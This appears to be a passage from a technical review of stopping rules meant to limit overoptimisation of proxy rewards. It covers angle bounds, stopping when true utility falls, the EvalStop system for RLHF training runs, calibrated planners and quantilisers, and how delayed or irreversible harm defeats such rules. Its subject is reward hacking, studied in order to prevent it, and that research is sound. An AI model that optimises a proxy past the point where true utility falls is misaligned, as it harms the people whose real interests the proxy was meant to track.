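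With the correct angle, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it also lost a lot of true reward. The average loss was about 10% in the random environments, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary gridworlds and 44% in gridworlds with a cliff. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would rise. In the two-dimensional example, if the wall turned the agent towards the true reward, stopping there would miss a gain of 2.9.

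In most runs, true reward would not have declined even without the stopping rule. In the rest, the rule tended to help only when true reward would otherwise have dropped by more than about a fifth of its full range. That figure comes from a line fitted to widely scattered results. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding a decline is essential.

If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection. A designer could estimate the angle from expert judgements of true reward, but would then need some measurements of that reward. Karwowski and colleagues also outline a version that switches to a better proxy with a smaller θ whenever the rule would stop optimisation. This version reaches the best policy if θ shrinks towards zero, which assumes increasingly accurate information about true reward.

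### Stopping when results get worse

Neth proposes a stopping rule that does not require a bound on the proxy's error. The designer optimises the best available proxy until true utility falls, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. The rule does not guarantee any improvement, since true utility may fall from the beginning, as it did in the drawer task.

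In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) automate a similar rule for services that train many language models on shared computers. Their system ends a training run after its test score falls twice in a row, then keeps the best saved version of the model. They tried it on simulated training curves. Of the simulated runs that used reinforcement learning from human feedback, 60% peaked and then declined, and 40% kept improving.

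| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row in the test score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

The test score was far more informative than the training loss, which levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time with a check after every 5% of training, but less than 1% with a check after every 30%.

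The rate of mistakes is low partly because healthy runs in Zhang and colleagues' simulation never stopped improving. If a run has levelled off and its test scores vary only by independent noise, any three successive scores will be in falling order one time in six. Over seven checks, such a run would trigger the rule 60% of the time. Stopping it would lose little improvement, but the designer might wrongly conclude that optimising the proxy had begun to do harm.

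Choosing the saved version with the best test score also causes the optimiser's curse, so that score is too high on average. Wahi therefore recommends a final test set that was not used to decide when to stop.

The rules differ mainly in what they require and in when they stop.

| Rule | What the designer needs | When optimisation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed n or KL budget | The location of the peak in a similar earlier run | At the budget |
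| Angle bound | The largest possible angle between proxy and true reward | When the proxy rises too slowly per unit of distance |
| Calibrated planner | Rankings of about 100 pairs of the planner's own plans | When the score rises too slowly per unit of √χ² |
| Stop when worse | Repeated evidence on whether true utility is falling | After the decline has begun |

If true utility is easy to measure and a small decline does no lasting damage, stopping when it starts to fall is usually better, because this captures most of the available gain. A rule based on an error bound gives up some of that gain to avoid any decline.

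### Delayed, hidden and irreversible harm

If harm takes time to appear, a rule that stops optimisation only after a measured decline stops it too late. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n curve, true utility peaks at a distance of 2. If the agent moves another 2 units before the harm shows up, the whole gain is lost. The designer can restore an earlier version of the model, but that does not undo what the later version did. A rule based on an error bound can stop optimisation before harm appears, but the bound has to include that harm. If testers judge each action within a day, their estimate of σ leaves out any harm that takes a year to appear.

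Neth points out that true utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster, or stay high because something else is improving. The designer would then stop a useful process or continue a harmful one. If there is a comparison group that the optimisation doesn't affect, it can help separate the causes.

Harm can also stay hidden because the measure of true utility shares the proxy's fault. Bakshi and Bose tested this with their human-labelled drawer model. When the person who had labelled its training data also ranked the 100 calibration pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When a different person ranked them, it succeeded in all 10. Part of the problem was that people could not decide on about 70% of the pairs. Correcting for this raised the first person's result to 10 out of 10.

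Stopping after a decline is the wrong kind of rule when harm is irreversible. Suppose an optimised policy takes a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, and each disaster loses 10,000 units of utility. The expected loss is 1 unit per action, but a test of 1,000 actions misses the disaster 90% of the time, and once it happens, stopping may be too late to save anything.

An angle bound helps only if it accounts for huge losses that the proxy ignores. When the true reward contains such a loss, the angle between it and the proxy can be close to 90° or larger. Close to 90°, the rule permits only the first straight stretch, up to the first face of the polytope, and beyond 90° even that stretch can lower true reward.

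A quantiliser's limit on probability ratios works even if nobody has identified the disastrous action. If the base policy takes that action once in a million times, setting q to 0.1 keeps the expected loss to at most 0.1.
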